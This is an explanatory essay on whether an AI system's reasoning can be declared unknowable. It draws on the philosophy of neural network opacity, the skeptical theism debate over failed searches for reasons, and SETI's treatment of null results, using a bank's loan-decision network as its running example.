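# Whether an AI System's Reasoning Can Be Declared Unknowable

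## What it means to call an AI's reasoning unknowable

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cannot say why a system gave a particular answer. A stronger claim is that nobody ever could, because the system's reasons lie beyond human understanding, and that looking for them is pointless. An output is *unexplained* if nobody has yet found an adequate explanation of it. It is *unknowable* if a stated kind of inquirer, with stated tools, could not grasp an adequate explanation however long they searched. Calling an output unknowable requires far more evidence than calling it unexplained, because it rules out the success of every future search of that kind.

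The dispute mostly concerns neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots, image generators and many classifiers. Older "symbolic" AI raised the problem much less because it applied written rules to symbols that already meant something to its programmers.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. In a network that decides on loans, the applicant's details enter as numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a unit receives an income score of 0.8 and a debt score of 0.3, and its weights are 0.75 and −0.6. The sum is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, which goes on to the next layer. The last layer produces a number that the bank reads as "lend" or "refuse".

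The *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what the network computes. They are the same for every applicant. The *activations*, such as the 0.42, are the numbers the network produces internally while processing an input, so they vary by applicant.

Engineers choose the layout of the network and a learning algorithm, but they don't set the weights by hand. The algorithm measures how far the network's outputs on past cases are from the right answers, and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

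The bank can print out every weight in its network. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that all the weights, even billions of them, are open to inspection, while the logic of the network stays "largely semantically unintelligible", meaning that people cannot in general say what the parts stand for or how they combine to give the output. The 0.42 above can still be read, roughly, as income less debts, but a unit further in combines hundreds of unlabeled numbers. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of a 0.42 at "neuron 456" that means nothing to anyone who looks at it. Because of numbers like this one, researchers examine and alter the internals of trained networks to study how they produce their outputs, a field called *interpretability*.

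Banks can keep a model's weights secret, and applicants may lack the mathematics to understand what a bank discloses. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) distinguishes both problems from the complexity of the computation, which affects all users equally. A court order would end the secrecy and a statistics course would teach applicants the mathematics, so only complexity gives grounds to suspect that the reasoning is unknowable.

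### Causes, reasons and predictions

When an AI system refuses a loan, the bank could give the applicant the decision's complete causal history, which is every multiplication and addition between the application form and the final number. But the applicant wanted a reason she can check, dispute or act on, such as debts that exceed half her income. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) describes this gap in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. The system contains all the information that produces the output, but not always in the form of reasons that a skilled human can understand as an explanation.

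People can sometimes still recover the reason for a network's output. Demichelis describes an image classifier that equated snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. This reason was bad but easy to state, even though the network's individual numbers were as meaningless as those in any other network.

With people the situation is close to the reverse. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts neural networks with human behaviour, which everyone explains by beliefs, desires and intentions without any detailed knowledge of neurons. A human loan officer supplies reasons and no mechanism. (Whether the officer's stated reasons are the true ones is a separate question.)

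Anyone who holds the weights can predict a network's output perfectly by running a copy of it, but doing so doesn't explain how the network produces that output. Creel makes the same point about tracing. An observer could follow an image through thousands of neurons, arrive at the right classification, and still not see why the network classified it that way or how much each neuron contributed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature.

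Weinberg's example is a good one, but it does not support pessimism. Turbulence and temperature are real properties of the water, and physicists understand them well through concepts they already had from other theories, as Humphreys notes of many such cases. Someone who finds no pattern in the tape has learned that the tape is a poor place to look for these properties.

Showing that a system is reliable also doesn't explain its reasoning. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method of making black-hole images where other methods provide independent checks on the results. A bank could likewise show that its network forecasts defaults accurately and still be unable to explain a decision to the applicant.

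### Opacity

*Opacity* is the condition of a system whose relevant workings an inquirer does not know. Much of the philosophical discussion starts from two definitions that Humphreys gave while writing about computer simulations:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if, at that moment, X is ignorant of at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements".
- The opacity is *essential* if complete knowledge of those elements is impossible for X, "given the nature of X".

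Only the definition of plain opacity includes a time t, because plain opacity can end when X learns something, while essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same.

Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. But the definition requires that understanding be impossible, and this evidence shows only that it is impossible in practice. He also granted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer, the opacity of the link between model and application would disappear. This could happen without any change in human nature, so the opacity he called essential depends at least partly on how much mathematics people have. However, Humphreys wanted philosophers to pay more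 attention to what people can do in practice, and he may have meant "essential" in a looser way than it sounds.

Creel argues that size, rather than speed, makes a computer program hard to understand. A line-by-line check of a large program could take longer than a human lifetime, and a person who finished it might still not understand how the steps work together. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the logs.

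Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, challenges the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". A computation can be divided into elements in many ways. If the elements are large, there are few of them and scientists can know them, so the process is not opaque. If they are small, nobody can know them all, but then it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The same dilemma applies to the loan network. An analyst can easily record each layer's output. Nobody can review a billion multiplications, but it is hard to believe that the answer to the applicant's question depends on every one of them. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, where a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On that account, to call a network's reasoning unknowable is to place it at the far end of a scale, and showing that the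 network is very opaque does not establish that it belongs there.

Humphreys later extended his view to machine learning. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) reconstructs the argument that scientists cannot always translate a deep network's internal representations into their own terms, because the computer, not a human, constructs these representations, and they are implicit and spread over many units. Ratti resists the pessimistic conclusion that humans lose control of science done with such tools, arguing that scientists keep meaningful control over other important components of the system. This reply leaves open whether anyone can understand the representations.

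### Which part is opaque

Creel's own contribution is to ask what exactly somebody fails to know. She distinguishes three levels of transparency.

*Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it even though humans wrote them, because over the years programmers add fixes that work but have no principled basis. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same model on two standard software packages found coding errors that their field had not noticed. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm would not reveal this.

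Each level can be present without the others, so a decision isn't inexplicable just because one level is missing. Suppose a clerk left a digit out of an applicant's income and the bank's network rejected her application. The bank can find the error in the record of that run and adequately explain the rejection, though nobody there knows what algorithm the network has learned.

Creel notes that "algorithm" in machine learning can mean either the procedure that guides the learning or the procedure that the network ends up with. Engineers wrote the learning procedure and know it, but they usually do not know the one the network learned.

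Someone can know the rule used to train a network without understanding how training unfolds. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish *prediction opacity*, not knowing what patterns the trained network encodes, from *learning opacity*, not knowing how the weights evolved during training. They trace learning opacity to three properties of training: small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results, each update feeds back into the next, and the outcome is sensitive to the training data. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn.

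That conclusion does not cover the trained network, as one of Stein and Raidl's own examples shows. A ball balanced on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other because of a push too small to notice. Nobody could have predicted which side, but anyone can see where the ball is once it has landed. Stein and Raidl do expect that a better understanding of learning would help with prediction opacity, but researchers can study the finished weights, which are stored on a disk, without reconstructing how training produced them.

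### Five claims of rising strength

"We cannot know why the system did that" can mean at least five things.

| Claim | Applied to a refused loan | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained so far | Nobody has found out why the network refused her. | Somebody finds out. |
| Beyond present methods | No existing technique could find out. | An existing technique succeeds, or a new one makes the claim out of date. |
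| Too costly in practice | Any technique, even an improved one, would take more labour or computing than people could spend. | A short cut, or much cheaper computing. |
| Impossible for humans, even with tools | No human could understand the explanation, with any instrument, any help and unlimited time. | One person understands one adequate explanation. |
| Impossible for any inquirer | No human, machine or other mind could understand it. | Any inquirer at all understands it. |

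Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They warn of reasoning "that we cannot yet trace". Because of the word "yet", their claim belongs in the top two rows of the table. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends impossibility claims, which belong at the bottom.

Evidence for a weak claim is often used to support a strong one. Suppose an analyst at the bank spends an afternoon running a standard explanation tool on the refused application, gets a different answer each time, and notes that she found no explanation. Her manager tells the complaints department that the model cannot be explained, and the department writes to the applicant that decisions of this kind are beyond human understanding. The analyst's tests are the only evidence for the letter. Nobody investigated the further claims the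 bank would have to establish to justify it: that her tool would have found an explanation if there was one, that no other tool would do better, that more time and money would not help, and that the obstacle lies in the human mind.

Scholarly papers also sometimes restate a claim of difficulty as a claim of impossibility. Creel writes that a machine-learned program "may fail" to be functionally transparent, that its final algorithm can be "difficult" for humans to understand, and that the workings of a neural network are unclear "without further analysis". Duede (2022) summarizes her view as saying that it is "not possible" to know which algorithm a deep network implements. Duede also says that Humphreys defined opacity as the impossibility of knowing the relevant factors, but Humphreys gave that definition only for *essential* opacity. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*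 (Duede 2023) repeats both formulations. Duede's main argument in the 2022 paper, that scientists can make sound discoveries with opaque networks, does not depend on the stronger wording, which is perhaps why it went unchallenged.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) rightly distinguish two kinds of opacity but then blur the distinction. They call a system opaque "in practice" when particular users lack the capacity or time to examine it, and opaque "in principle" when no human may be in a position to understand it. However, one of their grounds for opacity in principle is that the relevant mathematics or natural laws are "not (yet)" known, which shows only that a system is unexplained so far. Another is that networks set part of their own program without a human necessarily overseeing the process, although people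 can read programs they did not write. On these grounds, Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses.

### Who is asking, with what, and in how much detail

None of the five claims has a definite meaning until its author names an inquirer, a set of tools and a level of detail.

*Update Opacity* (2026) shows how much a system's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it. The paper deals with a system that gives a different output for the same input after an update, so that an application the network refused in March might pass in June. It attributes the opacity to a mismatch between the change in the system and the capacities of the particular people who have to make sense of it, often under limits of time, role and authority. A branch employee with ten minutes may be unable to explain a change that an engineer with both versions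 of the network could explain in a week.

Whether an AI's reasoning is unknowable depends just as much on the inquirer's tools. One person may have only a printout of the weights, another may also be able to alter the activations and watch what changes, and a third may have another AI system to help. If one of them fails to understand the reasoning, that is little evidence that the other two would fail.

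The level of detail is the easiest of the three to overlook. Demichelis distinguishes a local question (why did the bank refuse this person?) from a global one (what does anyone need in order to get a loan?), and an analyst may be able to answer only one of them. He then concludes that *complete* explicability is impossible. His argument draws on Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts. A useful map must hold less information than the territory, so a useful explanation must hold less than the network. That seems right, and it shows that no explanation can be both useful and complete. But it doesn't rule out an explanation that omits most of the network and correctly names the debts that led the bank to refuse the loan. Demichelis himself accepts partial interpretations. He is pessimistic about complete explanations, which storms and diseases don't have either.

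People who think an AI's reasoning can be known also have to state the level of detail they mean. Interpretability researchers describe networks at several scales, from single neurons to *features*, which are patterns of activations that stand for something, such as a city or a grammatical role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the features researchers extract are not the only way to divide up a network's activity, so two teams could explain the same refusal using different sets of features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by a belief that neural networks admit a mechanistic description humans can understand, but adds that the field does not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

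## The appeal to a mind whose reasons are beyond us

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades over what follows when nobody can think of a reason God would have for allowing some terrible thing. An all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God would presumably have a reason for each terrible thing he allowed. Some philosophers conclude that in some cases there is no reason, and therefore that no such God exists. Others reply that a mind so far above ours would often have reasons we could not see. People who call an AI's reasoning unknowable make a similar appeal, and philosophers of religion have already worked out in some detail how much such an appeal can establish.

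### Rowe's argument from pointless suffering

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that suffers terrible burns in a distant forest fire and takes days to die. The fawn made no free choice that led to this, and the pain does not build its character, so the usual explanations of why God allows evil seem not to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

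1. If God exists, he allows an evil only when allowing it is necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something worse.
2. Some evils, such as the fawn's suffering, are not necessary for anything of that kind.
3. So God does not exist.

Most of the dispute concerns step 2. Rowe supported it by arguing that people have thought hard about such cases and cannot see any good that the suffering serves, so there probably isn't one. He did not offer this as proof. *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism* (Perrine, 2022) explains that Rowe thought the argument could justify an agnostic in becoming an atheist. He also thought that a theist with strong enough evidence for God could reject the argument's conclusion and infer that the suffering does serve some good.

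The philosopher Stephen Wykstra calls the step from "we see no reason" to "there is no reason" a *noseeum inference*. The name comes from no-see-ums, biting insects that are normally too small to see. A camper who sees no insects on her arm has learned very little about whether no-see-ums are there.

*Skeptical theism* is a family of replies to arguments like Rowe's. Skeptical theists doubt that people can work out all of God's reasons, so they consider the failure to see a reason weak evidence that there is none. An atheist can accept both points, since neither presupposes that God exists.

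### Wykstra's condition

In 1984 Wykstra proposed a general test for such inferences, the Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. Under CORNEA, a person may claim on the basis of a situation *s* that "it appears that *p*" only if it is reasonable for her to believe that if *p* were false, *s* would probably be different in some way she could discern, given her faculties and how she has used them.

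The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of someone who sees no elephant in his office. He passes the test because he would almost certainly see an elephant if there were one. *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine, 2012) describes a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks it over carefully, sees no viruses, and concludes that it is clean. He fails the test because the needle would have looked the same to him if it had been covered in viruses.

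Wykstra thought Rowe was in the doctor's position. An infant cannot understand its parents' plans for it, and the gap between humans and God would be at least as wide, so we should expect to miss many of God's reasons even if he has them. Rowe did not contest CORNEA. He argued that his inference passes the test, because a loving parent who lets a child undergo painful surgery stays at the bedside, and God would likewise tell us his reasons or, failing that, comfort us. Skeptical theists answer that God's silence may serve some good we cannot see. The two sides mostly agreed about the form of the inference but disagreed about how likely people were to find God's reason if he had one.

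William Alston and Michael Bergmann attacked a different version of Rowe's argument, which treats the goods we know of as a sample. On this version, none of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so probably no good would. A gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper can infer in this way that hot peppers don't flower in early spring, but one who has grown only habaneros can't. Bergmann holds that the goods and evils we know of, and the connections we know of between them, may be representative of all there are, but that we have no good reason to think so.

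People can also know a goal and still not see how an action serves it. A chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win, but may be unable to see how a particular move helps, and some moves may look like mistakes to him.

### McBrayer's lottery ticket

McBrayer (2009), in *Cornea and Inductive Evidence*, argued that CORNEA is false because it would rule out a great deal of ordinary evidence. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket but have no idea how many tickets there are, so you have no view on whether yours will win. Then you learn that there are a million, and you reasonably believe that you will lose. But if your ticket were the winning one, you would still have learned that there were a million. CORNEA therefore has the absurd implication that this information does not entitle you to your belief.

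Wykstra and Perrine reply that McBrayer has misread the word "if". He imagines the nearest possible situation in which you win, where the lottery still has a million tickets and only the draw differs. They take the condition to be about the probability of your receiving this information, given that your ticket wins.

To keep the arithmetic simple, they suppose that, before you hear anything, the lottery is equally likely to have one ticket or a million. If you hold the winning ticket, it is about a million times more likely that yours was the only ticket than that you beat 999,999 others. So a winner would hardly ever hear from a reliable source that there are a million tickets, and hearing it is good evidence that you will lose. CORNEA gives the right answer when read this way.

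The defence works for the lottery, and the probability reading is the natural one for a search that finds nothing. However, the defence came with a restriction. Boyce (2014), in *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, notes that Wykstra at first took our failure to see God's reasons to be no evidence against them. Wykstra now claims only that it is not *levering* evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to move someone from an even-handed "don't know" to belief. Wykstra and Perrine put these states at probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.99. Evidence can raise a probability without coming near that standard. Seeing that the next playing card is red doubles the chance that it is the jack of hearts, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but it is still unlikely to be that card.

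### How much a failed search shows

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a formula for this. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that no graspable reason exists. Let *d* be the *detection probability*, the chance that the search would find a graspable reason if one existed. A *null result* is a search that finds no graspable reason.

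If no graspable reason exists, the search is certain to end in a null result, assuming that it never reports a false explanation. If a graspable reason does exist, the search misses it with probability 1 − *d*. The overall probability of a null result is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the share of it that comes from cases with no graspable reason is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

This is the probability, after the null result, that there is no graspable reason.

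Suppose that 100 of 1,000 puzzling outputs have no graspable reason, so that *p* = 0.1. A weak search with *d* = 0.2 explains 180 of the other 900 and misses 720, so it returns 820 null results. The 100 outputs with no graspable reason make up about 0.12 of these, so someone who started at 0.10 learns almost nothing from a null result. A strong search with *d* = 0.95 misses only 45 of the 900, so it returns 145 null results, and the same 100 outputs make up about 0.69 of them.

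| Detection probability *d* | After a null result, starting from *p* = 0.1 | Starting from *p* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In its probability form, CORNEA requires the evidence to have a probability below 0.5 if the claim is false. For a null result, this means *d* must be above 0.5. Perrine uses Bayes' theorem to show that evidence must meet this requirement to raise a person's probability for the claim from 0.5 or lower to above 0.99. Meeting the requirement isn't enough to reach 0.99, however. As the right-hand column shows, a search with *d* just above 0.5 takes an agnostic only to about two-thirds. To reach 0.99, she needs a search that would miss a real explanation only about once in a hundred times.

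Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs found a way to satisfy the 0.5 requirement by adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence. If the doctor with the dirty needle also rolls a die and gets a three, he can cite the roll together with the needle's clean look. That combination has a probability of at most one in six if the needle is contaminated, so it passes. Perrine answers that CORNEA is only a necessary condition, and that the doctor's evidence fails another one because it is exactly as improbable if the needle is clean. Adding a die roll doesn't affect the formula for a null result, which already compares the two cases.

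The assumption about false explanations matters a good deal. If the strong search also produces false explanations for half of the 100 outputs that have no explanation, only 50 of them end in a null result. The number of misses stays at 45, so the probability drops from 0.69 to about 0.53.

Repeating a weak search helps only if the repetitions fail independently. Ten independent searches with *d* = 0.2 would find a graspable reason about 89 percent of the time, and ten null results would raise 0.1 to about 0.51. Ten runs of one tool with the same blind spot would raise it hardly more than a single run. Skeptical theists make a similar point when critics try to combine many unexplained evils into one strong case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one sunrise counts against the theory that the earth circles the sun with the same face always turned towards it, but the next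 thousand sunrises don't count against the theory that the earth also spins.

None of this determines *p*, and the 0.1 here is only an illustration. Anyone who starts out thinking that most AI reasoning is beyond humans will still think so after a null result, but should not claim that the search showed it. *d* is easier to determine, because researchers can measure it on systems whose explanation they already know.

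### The same inference about an AI

CORNEA restricts inferences such as "We found no graspable reason for the refusal, so there is none." The bank based its letter to the refused applicant on one afternoon's search by one analyst using one tool. Unless the bank has grounds to believe that such a search would probably have found a graspable reason if there were one, it is making the same mistake as the doctor with the needle.

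Such a letter may sound like skeptical theism, since both appeal to reasons too deep for us, but its argument is Rowe's. It concludes that something is absent because nobody has found it. Skeptical theists hold that this inference is weak when the searcher is badly placed to find anything. Failing to find something in a network is therefore weaker evidence of its absence when the network is harder to inspect.

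Bergmann's point about samples also applies here. Even if every interpretability method in use has failed on a particular network, it follows that no method could succeed only if the methods people have invented so far are representative of all the methods they could invent. That seems a strange thing to believe about a young field.

The examples that skeptical theists use also count against the idea that the ignorance is permanent. The infant grows up and comes to understand what its parents were doing, the novice can study chess, and the doctor can put the needle under an electron microscope. In each case, someone who cannot see a reason or an object now might see it later, with training or a better instrument. Temporary ignorance is enough for the skeptical theists' argument, because they dispute a conclusion that Rowe drew from what people can see now. But calling an AI's reasoning unknowable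 means that no one could ever understand it, however long they searched, and the analogies don't support that claim.

Hidden reasons can still do legitimate work in an argument about AI. Suppose the refused applicant complains that nobody can find a sound basis for the decision, so it must have none. The bank can fairly answer that the network may have picked up a sound pattern that nobody has yet identified. If the searches so far were weak, this answer blocks her inference. It gives the bank no evidence that the pattern exists. At least three possibilities remain open:

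- The decision has an explanation that people could grasp and have not found.
- It rests on a sound pattern that no human could grasp.
- It rests on thousands of accidental correlations in the training data, which are as hard to grasp as a deep pattern would be and have no merit.

A strong search that found nothing would count against only the first of these. It would not distinguish profound reasoning from an unintelligible mess, because the search would fail in either case. The word "reasoning" tends to obscure this because it suggests that something sensible is going on.

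The philosopher Paul Draper raises a related problem for theism. He imagines two long-lived observers watching life evolve on earth, one a theist and the other a naturalist who thinks no mind guides the process. The naturalist expects the first animals that can feel pain to fare about as badly as plants did. The theist has reason to hesitate, because a good God might care more about creatures that suffer. On Draper's account, the naturalist's predictions keep coming true. Perrine and Wykstra (2014), in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, grant that stressing God's inscrutability seems to make matters worse for the theist, because a theory on which God might do anything for hidden reasons predicts nothing. The claim that the network has reasons beyond us has the same weakness. It fits a refusal and an approval equally well, so neither can support it.

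*Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* (Draper, 2014) adds that evils themselves may be strong evidence against God even if our inability to explain them is not. The same reasoning can apply to the loan network's mistakes. If most of the people it refused borrowed elsewhere and repaid on time, that record is evidence against the network, even if we know very little about how it works.

### What the appeal costs

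Critics of skeptical theism say that its doubt cannot be limited to God's reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "skeptical crowist" who denies that anybody knows all crows are black, because there might be purple crows we don't know about. This case is not very worrying, because crows are conspicuous and people have seen many of them, whereas skeptical theists give specific grounds for expecting to miss God's reasons.

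A deceiving God is more troublesome. If God may have hidden reasons for allowing anything, he may have hidden reasons for making a young earth look old, and a theist can't dismiss the idea by saying that she sees no reason for him to do so. Boyce gives the example of a patient who hears, before going under anaesthetic, that there is a fifty percent chance the surgeon will amputate both his hands. When he wakes, he sees hands. To take this as strong evidence that he still has them, he must think it unlikely that he would see hands if he had none. A skeptical theist can't reach that view by considering what motives God might have for deceiving the patient.

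Boyce answers that he doesn't have to. It is reasonable to trust perception unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, and the patient can infer from this that God is probably not deceiving him. Skeptical theism stops him from ruling out deception in one particular way, but it gives him no reason to suspect it. This seems a fair reply, since nearly everyone who rejects general skepticism needs some default trust of this kind. But it helps only with sources of belief that people cannot do without. A loan network is not one of them, since the bank can check its forecasts against what borrowers later do.

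The appeal also threatens to undermine our reasons for preventing evil. If every evil may have a hidden justification, it seems that a bystander who could easily prevent one shouldn't interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Some theists say that God has commanded people to relieve suffering, whatever his own reasons for allowing it. Others say that God's leaving an evil *possible* may serve the greater good even if the evil itself doesn't. For example, a parent who doesn't force a child to do her homework gives her the chance to become responsible, but a bad mark doesn't contribute to that good. A third reply is that our knowledge of good and evil may be a good guide to what we should do even if it is a poor guide to what God should do.

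That last reply applies best to AI. A loan officer who sees the network reject an applicant with a high income and no debts may wonder whether the decision rests on something she has missed. But she still has her own evidence and duties to the applicant. If the mere possibility of a hidden reason were enough to make her defer, she would have to defer every time, and human checks on the system would be useless in the cases that needed them.

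Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that the appeal undermines religious beliefs that many people hold only on God's word, such as belief in an afterlife. If our failure to see a reason for God to allow suffering doesn't show that he has none, the same is true of our failure to see a reason for him to lie to us. So skeptical theists must give up either their reply to Rowe or their confidence in God's word. The argument also undercuts the reply from divine commands, which assumes that God means what he commands.

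Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson answer that skeptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do all things considered. Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response* (2013) quotes their view that, other things being equal, God would tell us only the truth. Similarly, a poker player can know that it is generally better to keep aces without knowing whether Jones should keep his, since Jones may have to break up four of a kind to do it. But other things being equal, God would also prevent suffering, and the fawn suffered anyway. If hidden considerations can outweigh the general rule about suffering, it is hard to see why they could not outweigh the one about telling the truth.

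Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, argues that Wielenberg's reasoning is less plausible than the skeptical theist's own case against the noseeum inference. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* examines both replies, defends Wielenberg, and adds two arguments for his conclusion.

Wielenberg's dilemma applies to AI with little change. If a system's reasons for its decisions are beyond us, its reasons for what it tells us about those decisions may be too. Someone who argues that the system's reasoning is too deep for us to understand therefore cannot also cite its assurances that the reasoning is sound. Those assurances need independent support, such as a check on whether the system's earlier statements about itself were true.

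### When the appeal may end an inquiry

Theists define God as good and wise. If such a being exists and allowed the fawn to suffer, he had an adequate reason, whether or not anyone can see it. Someone with good independent grounds for believing in God can reasonably stop asking whether there was a reason. Nobody doubts that the bank's network exists, but it may be bad at judging loans, since the definition of a neural network doesn't include good judgment.

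A track record can partly justify assuming that a mind has good reasons we can't see, as the definition of God does for theists. A novice who can't see the point of a grandmaster's move should usually assume it has one, because grandmasters win. If a stranger in the park played the same move, the novice would have no such grounds, and the move might well be a blunder. The grandmaster's results show only that she is good at chess, so they give the novice no reason to take her advice on other subjects, such as mortgages.

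An AI has to earn deference in the same way, domain by domain, and the domains may be narrower than they look. Suppose the network has forecast defaults accurately for ten years among people with salaries. That is some reason to think a puzzling refusal of a salaried applicant has a sound basis. The reason is much weaker if the applicant is self-employed and the network has handled few people like her, or if the economy has changed since the bank last checked the network's accuracy. Even within the proven domain, the record supports the network's decisions in general, and a single refusal may still be a mistake, just as a grandmaster's move can be.

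Even a good record settles only whether to rely on an output, not whether anyone could understand it. A chess program such as AlphaZero can be far stronger than any human and still use ideas that strong players can learn. Researchers can test this by trying to teach them those ideas. Similarly, not all theists treat God's superiority as a reason to stop looking for God's purposes. Perrine and Wykstra reject the extreme forms of skeptical theism in favour of a moderate one, on which people may slowly see more of those purposes, though not clearly.

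## How the search for extraterrestrial intelligence treats silence and strange signals

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for *technosignatures*, observable traces of non-human technology. Astronomers have been searching since about 1960, mostly with radio telescopes. *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet made a repeatable detection.

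SETI researchers mostly get null results, and they have to decide how much they can infer from the silence about whether anyone is out there. Occasionally they record a signal they can't explain and have to decide whether a mind produced it. People who call an AI's reasoning unknowable often make both inferences at once. They say that nobody has found an explanation, so none can be found, and that the numbers inside the network look so strange that they must belong to a way of thinking far from ours.

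### How much of the haystack anyone has searched

Some critics of SETI take the silence as evidence that the galaxy does not hold many technological species. They argue that we would have noticed one by now if it did, so further searching is a waste of time. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) replied in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* by calculating how much searching had been done.

A radio telescope can miss a signal because it points the wrong way, is tuned to the wrong frequency, stops observing too soon, or isn't sensitive enough. Wright and colleagues treat each way of missing a signal as one of nine dimensions of a "Cosmic Haystack", and they set limits on each dimension to give the haystack a definite size.

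| Dimension | What a complete search would cover |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Every transmitter at least as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo, about 10 trillion watts |
| Position (three dimensions) | The whole sky, out to about 33,000 light years |
| Central frequency | 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz |
| Bandwidth | Signals up to 20 megahertz wide |
| Repetition | Anything from a continuous signal to one that repeats once a year |
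| Polarization | Any |
| Modulation | Steady signals with a modest drift in frequency |

Modulation is the way a signal varies, for instance to carry a message. Wright and colleagues call it a "catch-all" and could not put it on a scale, so they held it fixed and calculated a volume in the other eight dimensions. They then worked out how much of that volume each past survey had covered, meaning the part in which it would have detected a signal. A survey of 692 nearby stars by Breakthrough Listen, a large SETI programme, covered less than one part in a billion billion. All the surveys together covered about six parts in a billion billion. The same share of the Earth's oceans is about 8,000 litres, between the volumes of a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. Finding no signals in such a small share of the volume does not show that there are none in the rest.

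Jill Tarter and her colleagues had earlier compared the search to one glass of seawater. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind that comparison, from 0.07 millilitres if transmitters last 100 years to 2,100 litres if they last three billion years.

Wright and colleagues' figure also depends heavily on the limits they chose. The volume of their haystack grows with the fifth power of the distance limit. Three of those powers come from the volume of space, and two from the weakening of signals with the square of distance. Halving the limit would shrink the haystack by a factor of 32. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the measure ignores likelihood, so regions where a signal is very improbable can make up much of the total. Wright and colleagues accept that their haystack includes vast stretches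 of empty space, and that coverage of continuous signals from nearby stars is many orders of magnitude better. They also warn against concluding that the search is hopeless, since the whole haystack would have to be searched only to prove that it contains no signals.

### Silence as an upper limit

Wright and colleagues think that even a very insensitive experiment can teach us something. They retell the story of a referee who complained that the experiment in an early paper on neutrinos from the sun was too insensitive to have any bearing on the question. The referee compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon, and concluding that the moon was more than eight feet from the summit. Wright and colleagues respond that this conclusion is true, and that the people who first established it learned something about the cosmos and gave the next experimenter a limit to improve on.

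SETI researchers publish null results in the same spirit, as an *upper limit* on how common transmitters of a stated kind can be. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, sets out the calculation. Let *f* be the fraction of stars that have a transmitter the search could detect, *η* the chance that the software catches its signal, and *D* the share of the time it beams towards Earth. The chance of a detection at any one star is then *f* × *η* × *D*, and the chance of finding nothing at *n* stars is

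(1 − *f* × *η* × *D*)ⁿ.

The upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5 percent. When *η* and *D* are both close to 1, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 stars are silent, at most about 1 percent of such stars have a detectable transmitter. If the software detects half of all signals, the limit doubles to 2 percent.

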